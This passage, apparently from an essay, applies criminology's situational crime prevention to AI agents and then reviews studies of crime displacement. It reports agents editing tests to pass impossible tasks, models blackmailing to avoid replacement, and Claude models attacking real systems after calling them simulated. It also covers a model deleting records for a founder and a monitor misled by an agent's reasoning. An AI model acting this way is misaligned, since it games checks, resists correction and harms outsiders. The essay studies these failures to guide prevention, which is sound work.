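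They then altered the automated tests to contradict the written description of each task. They either changed one expected answer, so that a test required 3 where the description implied 2, or kept the original test and added another that required a different result. The agents could see and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the description and not to modify the tests. An agent that followed these instructions would fail every task, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

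GPT-5 cheated on the SWE-bench tasks 76 percent of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54 percent of the time when two tests contradicted each other. The contradiction may have made it more obvious that the task was faulty. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 percent of the time.

More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, which fits the formula's prediction that ability lowers the threshold. *PropensityBench* could not test this properly because using its forbidden tool doesn't take the skill that cheating in a large software project does. But Zhong and colleagues tested only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The newer Claude models among them also cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training can evidently outweigh the effect of ability.

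The instructions had a large effect on cheating in the shorter problems. Zhong and colleagues compared four versions of the instructions on tasks with contradictory tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Another dropped the demand to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time under both. Removing the impossible demand did not stop the cheating, perhaps because the agents still received a failure message after each attempt.

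The strictest version instructed agents to look for faulty tests and, if they found any, to stop and explain the fault rather than force the code to pass. It cut cheating to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. These instructions gave agents an alternative to cheating as well as forbidding it.

Strict instructions reduced cheating much less on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time with looser instructions and 54 percent with strict ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55 to 50 percent. The strict instructions may have had less effect there because the agent had no real way to stop. If it submitted honest work, the test returned another failure and required it to continue for a fixed number of turns.

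Zhong and colleagues then gave the agent a way to exit the task. If it found a fault in the task, it could submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, and the run ended immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Instructions that only told the two OpenAI models to stop did not produce such a large drop. However, the exit came with an extra instruction, whose wording may account for some of the improvement.

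Repeated failure had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent. Some of that rise may come from frustration in Wortley's sense, a blocked route to a goal, but more submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat. On sound tasks, the extra attempts raised the success rate from 80 to 83 percent, so removing the feedback would mean fewer of those tasks are solved.

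Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also made agents worse at the original tasks. It is unclear whether this counts as removing a prompt or raising the effort, because a visible test file may suggest cheating and also supplies the information an agent needs to do it. Cornish and Clarke had the same difficulty classifying the features that influence human offenders, since a single feature can suggest a crime to one person and make it easier for another.

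### How much a sanctioned exit has to be worth

A sanctioned exit raises V from zero to whatever the agent has learned to expect from stopping. For the less capable agent in the worked example, an exit worth slightly more than 1 makes the workaround unattractive. For the more capable agent, whose workaround has a net value of 6.8, an honest report that the task is impossible must earn about 7 out of 10 points. Even 7 points is enough only if the agent loses the credit for stopping when it tries the workaround first.

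OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack is to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This can raise V, because an agent can earn some credit even when its run is unsuccessful. Asking for clarification can raise V further, because the answer may make an impossible task possible. If someone corrects the faulty test, the agent can earn full marks through permitted work, which removes the conflict.

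A generous reward for reporting that a task is impossible can lead agents to stop too early. Suppose an agent is sure to solve a task if it has a solution, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it has none. If solving the task earns 10 points and failing earns none, working is worth 6 points on average. If any report that the task is impossible earns 7, the agent will stop, although it would probably have succeeded. It will stop whenever it puts the chance that the task is impossible above 30 percent.

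The grader can reduce this problem by giving credit only for correct reports. A report is then worth 7 points times the chance that it is right, so stopping earns more than working only when the agent is more than about 59 percent sure. But this also makes the exit less competitive with workarounds. At 60 percent certainty, a report is worth 4.2 points on average, compared with 6.8 for the workaround. The developer would still need barriers, monitoring or a strong rule when the agent is unsure.

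To check reports, someone must also know which tasks are impossible. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* are suitable because the researchers broke them deliberately. A developer could mix similar tasks with sound ones in training, reward accurate reports and penalize false ones. In the Hugging Face incident, it was hard to tell in advance which of the unsolved tasks had a solution, so a grader could have rewarded some unfounded reports and rejected some correct ones.

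Agents may not overuse the exit much in practice. Zhong and colleagues found that offering an exit reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks by a relatively small amount, and they recommend offering one where possible. But their agents received no extra training on when to use it, and reinforcement learning with a generous reward for stopping could increase overuse.

### Conflicts that come with the work

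Developers cannot remove every conflict. A test of a model's limits must include tasks the model may be unable to do, and a company must be free to replace an AI model or change its strategy. The company can still choose what the agent learns about such plans and what the agent may do if it objects. In the simulated company, for example, the operator could have left out the overriding goal, withheld emails about the replacement and given the agent a person to contact with concerns. The experiment supports leaving out the goal, at least for some models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80 percent of runs when it had a clashing goal and faced replacement, and in none when it faced replacement alone.

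Keeping an agent uninformed is less dependable because a capable agent with broad access may find the plan anyway, as the agents in these stories did when they read the company's email. If it discovers that someone hid the plan from it, it may also have less reason to trust later assurances. Cornish and Clarke's conditions suggest that making the setting easier to leave would be a more durable remedy, since provocations most affect those who cannot get away from them.

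Some agents use workarounds even when a good permitted option is available. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past a sandbox even though it was free to report its result on Slack, so an exit would have added little. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, such a model resembles an offender who arrives ready to act. They expected controlling provocations to do little against such offenders.

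An agent can also do harm by obeying. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. He asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a final payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then to remove the payment from a list of the company's assets. GPT-5.5 did both, although it faced no threat, deadline or technical failure. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. The founder had called the entry for the payment outdated, and GPT-5.5 repeated this when it told him the entry was gone.

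## Removing excuses

In criminology, an excuse is a reason that lets an actor treat a forbidden act as permitted or harmless. For example, when the founder called the record of his payment "outdated", he made deleting it sound like tidying up. Techniques for removing excuses are based on the idea that people often find an excuse before they commit an offence, so taking it away could stop them.

### Breaking rules one believes in

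Many young offenders seemed to accept the rules they broke. *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) noted that many felt guilt or shame, admired honest people, and distinguished between people they could victimise and people they could not. Sykes and Matza therefore doubted an influential theory of the 1950s, which held that young offenders belonged to a subculture whose values reversed those of law-abiding society.

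Sykes and Matza based their explanation of delinquency on the fact that most rules have exceptions. Criminal law, for example, accepts pleas of self-defence, necessity and compulsion. They argued that delinquents extend such exceptions to cases that neither the courts nor society at large would accept. They called this neutralization and described five forms of it.

| Form | What an offender may tell himself |
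|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Bad company led me into it |
| Denial of injury | I was only borrowing the car |
| Denial of the victim | The shopkeeper is a crook and had it coming |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who blame me are hypocrites |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I couldn't let my friends down |

An offender can also lose sight of a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract, as often happens in crimes against property.

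Removing excuses can prevent an offence only if the offender makes them beforehand. Sykes and Matza argued that excuses also come before the offence and make it possible. They didn't test this claim in their paper, however, and an interviewer who meets an offender afterwards can't easily tell whether the excuse or the offence came first.

### Rules, signs and public toilets

Clarke and Ross Homel added guilt and shame to the list of situational techniques. Discussing their revised classification, Wortley explains that some settings let people hide from themselves the full criminal nature of what they are about to do. A measure that makes this harder raises m, the weight of the rule in the formula for workarounds.

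The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 43* describes the main techniques. Setting rules removes ambiguity that people would otherwise exploit. Posting instructions stops people from claiming ignorance and marks exactly where a rule applies. Alerting conscience means reminding people of a rule at the point where they might break it, as with a sign at a shop entrance that reads "Shoplifting is stealing" or a roadside board that shows drivers their speed without fining them. Assisting compliance makes the rule easier to follow. For example, Enrico Ferri suggested building public toilets when his teacher, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, wanted to lock up people who urinated in the street.

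The evidence for these techniques is thin. The Center cites studies in which warning signs significantly reduced illegal parking in spaces for disabled drivers, but it notes that researchers have seldom evaluated posted instructions. It gives no figures for speed boards. The parking result also has more than one explanation, because the signs both remove the excuse of ignorance and remind drivers that they might get a fine.

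The Center includes alcohol in this category because drinking makes people less aware that they are breaking the law. Its most striking figures come from Barrow, a small town in Alaska, where alcohol-related calls for service fell by 81 percent and serious crimes by 43 percent after the town banned alcohol sales in 1994. These before-and-after figures come from a submission for a policing award. A ban on alcohol also does much more than remove an excuse, so the figures are little evidence of whether a rule or a sign would work alone.

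### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the start of a form instead of at the end. Signing first was meant to alert their conscience before they had a chance to lie. Moving the signature cost almost nothing, and governments around the world put time and effort into using the method.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested the idea six times with 5,794 participants and found no effect. The five original researchers were among the authors. The last study repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, in which people solved puzzles and were paid according to the scores and travel expenses they reported on a tax form. In the original experiment, with 101 participants, signing first seemed to lower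 reported scores by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. In the repeat, with 1,235 participants, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

The 2012 paper also included a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Kristal and colleagues found that the two groups' average odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Random assignment of so many people should have prevented such a gap. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

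Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, and stress that they make no claim about honour codes or oaths in general. Several laboratory experiments have found less cheating among people who made an honesty pledge than among people who did not. But signing first, an easy and plausible appeal to conscience, spread widely based on results that failed to replicate. A developer who adds a line about integrity to the top of an agent's instructions has no better reason to assume that it works than those who adopted signing first.

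### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests began with unclear rules. In each test, the agent's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions falsely stated that the agent had no internet access and did not otherwise specify which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth incident, described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

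In September 2026, Anthropic revised this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic considered it a mistake to have made such strong claims. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

The case for bias is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged that 79 percent did. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in about 1 percent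 of its actions.

Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged it in almost none, although the evidence had not become weaker. In another comparison, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question was presented as a private note, but in only 13 percent otherwise.

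At one point, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. It lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead anyway. More generally, when Anthropic challenged the model after it had admitted some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

Under the formula, an agent could sincerely hold a strong rule and still break it by convincing itself that the target is unlikely to be real. In the worked example, the workaround was worth 6.8 to the more capable agent when the rule had a weight of 1. Suppose the agent instead gives a weight of 20 to leaving real outsiders alone. If it is certain that the target is real, the workaround is worth 7.8 minus 20, or −12.2. If it thinks the chance is 5 percent, the rule counts for only 1, and the workaround is worth 6.8 again.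 The agent would go ahead whenever it put the chance below 39 percent.

### When the excuse fails and the act goes on

That calculation is valid only if the excuse affects the decision. Anthropic could test this by returning a model to the moment of decision, editing what it had just seen and letting it continue, which criminologists cannot do with people.

Weakening Mythos 5's excuse that it was in a simulation mostly failed to change what it did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real led it to write that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of replays with or without those stronger signs. Its talk of a simulation therefore looks more like a justification for a choice it had already made than the reason for that choice.

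In replays where Anthropic removed the ambiguity by adding a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22 percent of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 seems to have given some weight to the rule against attacking real systems, but it set the rule aside if it had any doubt that a system was real.

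Written reasoning had more influence on another model in the incidents, an internal research model that had concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet. In the original run, it stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. This was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. It stopped every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement called the internet simulated.

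Each replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, so comparisons between replays are more reliable than any single rate. Those comparisons suggest that an excuse can cause misbehavior in one model and have little effect in another, so a developer cannot tell whether an excuse matters by reading the model's reasoning.

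### Who gave permission

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different excuse. It failed to find the hidden information on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run with different cues and measured how often the model took any action against the company's site.

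| Cue added to the transcript | Replays with any action against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had never denied it. Evidence that the attack was unauthorised contradicted the model's excuse. With the notice on the site, the model only read information, such as public pages, in nearly all its remaining actions. Clarke's insistence on highly specific crimes applies here too, because a warning has to contradict the particular excuse being used.

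In just 1.5 percent of replays, Opus 4.7 questioned unprompted who owned the site or whether it was authorised. When Anthropic asked the model directly whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. A developer could write that question into the instructions, requiring an agent to name the person or document that permits it to access a new system.

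The timing of a reminder also matters. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three turns since the message. Without the message, it never stopped. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the start would have been many turns back by the time it was relevant. An agent's software could instead repeat the scope whenever the agent tries to contact a system it has not used before, much as a parking sign is posted at the space it applies to.

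### What to do when the instructions run out

Three of the four runs that Anthropic describes in detail went wrong after the agent lost its assigned target or couldn't get what it needed from that target. The instructions covered how the exercise should go but not what to do if it broke down. In the research model's case, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the agent was still working.

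Anthropic replayed that run with a new instruction that let the agent end the task without penalty if it believed a fault had made the task impossible. To do so, the agent had to enter a command and give a valid justification. In replays that started when the target disappeared, the agent always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, after the agent had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. An exit therefore seems to work best before the agent starts to justify continuing.

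Like the toilets in Ferri's remedy, an abort command helps only if it is available. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort. A configuration fault blocked the command, and seven more attempts during the run also failed. The agent eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, though it never claimed to be in a simulation.

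Even clear instructions do not always keep agents within the rules. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that agents could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. Stricter instructions also had limited effect on the larger software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*.

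The excuses also persisted. In 76 percent of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but believed the people it met were bots or actors, which is a fairly literal form of the excuse known as denial of the victim. The newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they stated that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, and an AI auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so these rates may overstate how often the models would do this to real systems. But Mythos 5 had made the same claim about systems that were real.

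### How a model learns an excuse and who believes it

An agent may conclude that its situation isn't real because most training environments are simulations. In one of them, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's payment card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but used it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts justified this way in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, and suggests that models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

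Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common, appearing in roughly 2 to 4 percent of episodes in the five models Anthropic checked. The most common kind was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. Because these rates did not rise during training, Anthropic could not conclude that the scoring had rewarded such reasoning, and it found no single cause.

Training can also discourage excuses. Anthropic had prepared tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10 for the severity of biased reasoning, the final model had a median of 4 in simulated tests, while a version trained with more such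 tasks had a median of 2.

An excuse can do damage even when it didn't influence the agent that wrote it, because someone else may believe it. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch intentions that the actions alone would not reveal, but it should also judge the actions separately.

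### Supplying an excuse during training

Inoculation prompting seems to contradict this approach, because it deliberately gives the model an excuse by telling it during training that cheating is acceptable. The method addresses a side effect of reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in programming environments where cheating was possible, and the models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly. For example, they sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried.

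Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect independently with Llama 3.3 70B. They used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, adapted from *ImpossibleBench*, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They trained it five times in each condition. The models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time by the end of training.

Jose and Stastny then tested for unrelated misconduct. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that had learned to cheat without an excuse scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of ten kinds of misalignment. Other models were trained with an added instruction, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this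 case". They also learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

One explanation, from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), is that training changes a model more when the behaviour it has to learn is surprising. If a model is rewarded for cheating without permission, training can make cheating more likely by turning it into the kind of model that cheats, which brings other bad behaviour with it. If the instructions asked for cheating, the same behaviour is unsurprising, so there is less pressure for a general change.

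They demonstrated this with a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction and asked other questions, the model answered in English but often kept the capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not learn to use Spanish in general.

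The same reasoning explains why an excuse can help in training and do harm in use. Developers cannot always prevent cheating during training, so they try to tie it to an explicit permission. When the model is in use, that permission is absent and the model should have no reason to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

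The method is sensitive to wording. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that it reduced unwanted behaviour in four kinds of training on example answers. One of these taught a model to agree with users who were wrong. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected against this, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

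Inoculation prompting also doesn't work everywhere. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' result and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method only partly protects against reward hacking itself during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nevertheless used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

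Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the excuse in advance, as a belief. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than with no excuse. As in the Mythos 5 replays, the reasons the model gave predicted its behaviour poorly.

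Inoculation also leaves the excuse in place as a possible trigger for misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and inoculated them against broader misalignment, but an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still trigger it. A user might give such a cue, or an agent might write its own, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that nothing around it was real. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, even statements that mean the opposite of an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment if they resemble it in form. A developer who has told a model in training that cheating is acceptable therefore needs to test whether a later instruction not to cheat triggers misalignment.

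## Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

The oldest objection to situational crime prevention is that a determined offender will go elsewhere. If that were always true, locks and cameras would only change who became the victim. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, trace the objection to the dispositional theories that Clarke had criticised. Those theories implied that changing the setting could alter the pattern of crime but not the total amount.

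Routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson published in 1979, holds that the amount of crime depends on the supply of suitable targets and capable guardians as much as on the number of likely offenders. Fewer targets and more guardians should therefore reduce crime, and the theory gives no reason to expect blocked crime to move elsewhere. Clarke and Cornish's theory of choice predicts that a thwarted offender will switch to another crime only if it offers roughly the same benefits without much more effort or risk.

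### Six ways crime can move

In 1976, Reppetto described the first five forms of displacement in the table below. Later writers added a sixth, in which a new offender takes over from one who has stopped or gone to prison. Most of the examples come from *Displacement* (1994), a review by Hesseling, a researcher at the Dutch Ministry of Justice.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | After a curfew kept Detroit's juveniles at home at night, a larger share of the city's crime took place in the afternoon |
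| Place | Thieves leave Underground stations that have cameras for stations nearby |
| Target | Car thieves pass over new cars with steering locks and take older ones |
| Method | Post office robbers who can't get past a new screen threaten the cashier with a gun |
| Offence | Burglary slows on a housing estate with new security devices, but vehicle theft rises |
| Offender | A new drug dealer takes over the corner of one the police have arrested |

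An offender can make several of these changes at once. A burglar might try a new neighbourhood, at a different hour, with different tools.

Some displaced crimes do less harm than the crimes they replace. After security screens went up in 1,300 London post offices, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts became more common, mostly because robbers now threatened staff with firearms at the screen. Ekblom, who studied the scheme, thought these robbers were likely to fail because such robberies were largely bluff and the screen put the robbers at a psychological disadvantage. The post offices lost less money, but robbers still pointed guns at some cashiers.

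Observers can also mistake unrelated crime for displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* describes a claim that closing a marijuana market had pushed dealers to nearby corners. Other officers looked more closely and found that the corner dealers sold heroin, had started before the marijuana market opened, and included nobody from it. Complaints about the marijuana market had probably made people notice drug dealing they had previously ignored.

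In Detroit, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13 to 22 percent, but a share can rise just because crime falls at other hours. If the number of afternoon crimes had stayed the same, total crime would have had to drop by about 41 percent to produce that rise. Some crime probably did move to the afternoon, but the change in share does not show how much.

### Diffusion of benefits

Crime sometimes also falls in places that a prevention measure does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits and defined it as the spread of a measure's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or times it was aimed at. Earlier researchers had noticed the effect and given it names such as "halo effect" and "free bonus", but had not recognised it as a general pattern.

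Clarke and Weisburd proposed two causes. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far a new risk extends. For example, a bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests. Children knew that a camera could identify them but did not know which buses had one.

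The University of Surrey had a similar result in its car parks. In the year after it installed cameras, theft and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Incidents fell just as much in the one car park the cameras did not cover. Guards using the system made three arrests soon after it started, which may have helped convince thieves that the whole campus had become risky.

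The other cause is discouragement, in which offenders conclude that a crime is no longer worth the effort, even if they are no more likely to be caught. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke in to empty coin-operated gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced these meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the estate. Once enough coin meters were gone, a burglar could no longer choose a home at random and expect to find cash.

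In the formula for workarounds, deterrence raises the offender's estimate of q, the chance of getting caught. Discouragement lowers his estimate of p, the chance of success, or raises his estimate of e, the effort. Either can reduce crime where nothing has changed, as long as the offender doesn't know this.

Extra policing can reduce crime even when the added officers are off duty, but this effect may not last. In April 1965, New York increased its transit police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 and put them on every subway train and at every station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies immediately fell at night and also during the day, when the extra officers were absent. After about eight months, robberies began to rise again, much faster during the day than at night. Robbers may have gradually learned when the patrols were on duty.

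Clarke and Weisburd suggested ways to prolong the uncertainty. Police could rotate crackdowns at random, or hide tracking devices in randomly chosen cars without revealing which ones. They also cited parts of New Jersey where the telephone company introduced Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call. Annoying calls fell by about 20 percent, although only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device. But as Hesseling notes, the company had also introduced a code that customers could dial to record the last caller's number. The real risk to callers had therefore increased by more than the Caller-ID devices alone would account for.

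### Measuring displacement with a target, a buffer and a control

Researchers look for displacement from one place to another by comparing three areas. The target area, A, receives the measure. The buffer, B, surrounds it and is where displaced crime seems most likely to go. The control area, C, is far enough away to be unaffected, so it shows what would probably have happened without the measure.

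Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, pointed to the lack of standardised research on displacement. Their measure, the weighted displacement quotient, divides the change in the buffer by the change in the target, with both expressed relative to the control:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Here 0 marks the period before the measure and 1 the period after it. Suppose crimes in the target fall from 100 to 60 while crimes in the control stay at 200. A/C falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. If crimes in the buffer rise from 50 to 60, B/C rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a change of 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by −0.2 gives −0.25, so displacement into the buffer offset a quarter of the reduction in the target.

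The table shows this case and three others. The target falls from 100 to 60 in all of them.

| Buffer | Control | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | stays at 200 | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain moved |
| 50 to 45 | stays at 200 | 0.125 | Diffusion equal to an eighth of the gain |
| 50 to 45 | 200 to 180 | 0 | Neither |
| 50 to 45 | 200 to 160 | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain moved |

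A quotient of −1 means the buffer lost as much as the target gained, and anything lower means the measure did more harm than good. The quotient is useful only if crime in the target fell relative to the control, since otherwise there is no gain to compare with the change in the buffer.

Crime in the buffer falls by the same amount in the last three rows, so only the control distinguishes diffusion from displacement. This may explain a disagreement about cameras in London Underground stations. Clarke and Weisburd cite a 1979 study in which theft and robbery fell both at stations with cameras and at nearby ones, and suggest diffusion as the explanation. Hesseling cites a 1980 study, apparently of the same cameras, which concluded that some crime had moved to stations without them, especially the seven closest. Both accounts could have the figures right if crime fell at the nearby stations but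 fell further elsewhere.

### What the reviews found

Hesseling found 49 evaluations that had looked for displacement after an apparently successful measure, and six studies that interviewed offenders. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 40 percent of these 55 studies reported no displacement, and six of those reported diffusion. The other 60 percent therefore found some displacement. Hesseling concluded that displacement is not inevitable and is limited when it occurs.

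He had to rely on each study's own conclusion, because few reported how much crime had moved. This matters in cases such as a police campaign in the District of Columbia, where reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs, but the researchers concluded that no crime had moved there. If all of the suburban rise had come from the city, it would have offset 45 percent of the city's reduction. Suburban crime may have been rising anyway, so the researchers could have been right, but another reader might have counted the study differently.

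John Eck's 1993 review of 33 studies was more favourable. Only three found substantial displacement, and the other 30 found little or none.

Guerette and Bowers published a larger review in 2009, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes. Of more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. Those 102 contained 574 observations, because many checked several places or forms. Two reviewers assessed each observation independently, and they found signs of displacement in 26 percent and of diffusion in 27 percent.

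These percentages show how often researchers saw any sign of movement, however small, not that a quarter of blocked crime moves. Chance alone would make crime figures rise about as often as they fall, so the near-equal percentages may partly reflect random variation. Thirteen of the studies are a better guide to the amount because they had enough data to compare the shift with the gain. When crime moved to another place in those studies, the shift was on average smaller than the gain.

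Later reviews added formal statistical tests. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 16 studies of policing in small areas. Crime in the surrounding areas did not change significantly, though the results leaned towards a decrease (diffusion of benefits). Crime also fell in the surrounding area in most of the 36 studies with usable crime counts, but Bowers and colleagues could not test that pattern statistically. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures in larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

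In most of the studies in such reviews, researchers set out to measure something else and checked for displacement afterwards. An experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, was designed to detect it. Weisburd (2010) explains in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* that the researchers knew of no earlier study with displacement as its main outcome. They chose one area with concentrated drug dealing and violence and another with concentrated prostitution. Police worked intensively in both while the researchers monitored the surrounding streets.

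Weisburd and colleagues reported in 2006 that crime had not simply moved to nearby streets, and that those streets seemed to have benefited. This is stronger evidence than a check for displacement added to a study afterwards, but it comes from two sites in one city and does not show whether offenders went further away.

### Steering locks on some cars or all of them

Steering column locks are the standard example of displacement from one target to another. Britain required them only on new cars, and in London thefts of older cars then rose by about as much as thefts of new cars fell. With older cars as the buffer and no adjustment for a control, the quotient is about −1, so all the thefts prevented on new cars seem to have shifted to older ones. Hesseling cites a 1980 analysis by Mayhew and colleagues that found an older car's risk of theft had almost doubled.

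West Germany required the locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell across the country. A German thief could not avoid the locks by choosing an older car. A London joyrider could, because there were plenty of older cars without locks on the same streets, and they suited joyriders just as well as new ones. The comparison is loose, since the two countries introduced the locks at different times and differed in other ways.

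This kind of displacement shrinks as owners scrap their old cars, so four years of London figures cannot show the long-term effect of the British rule, which would eventually cover nearly every car. The later Dutch study of immobilisers covered a longer period and found that thieves shifted to older cars but total theft still fell.

### Twice the police in Bogotá

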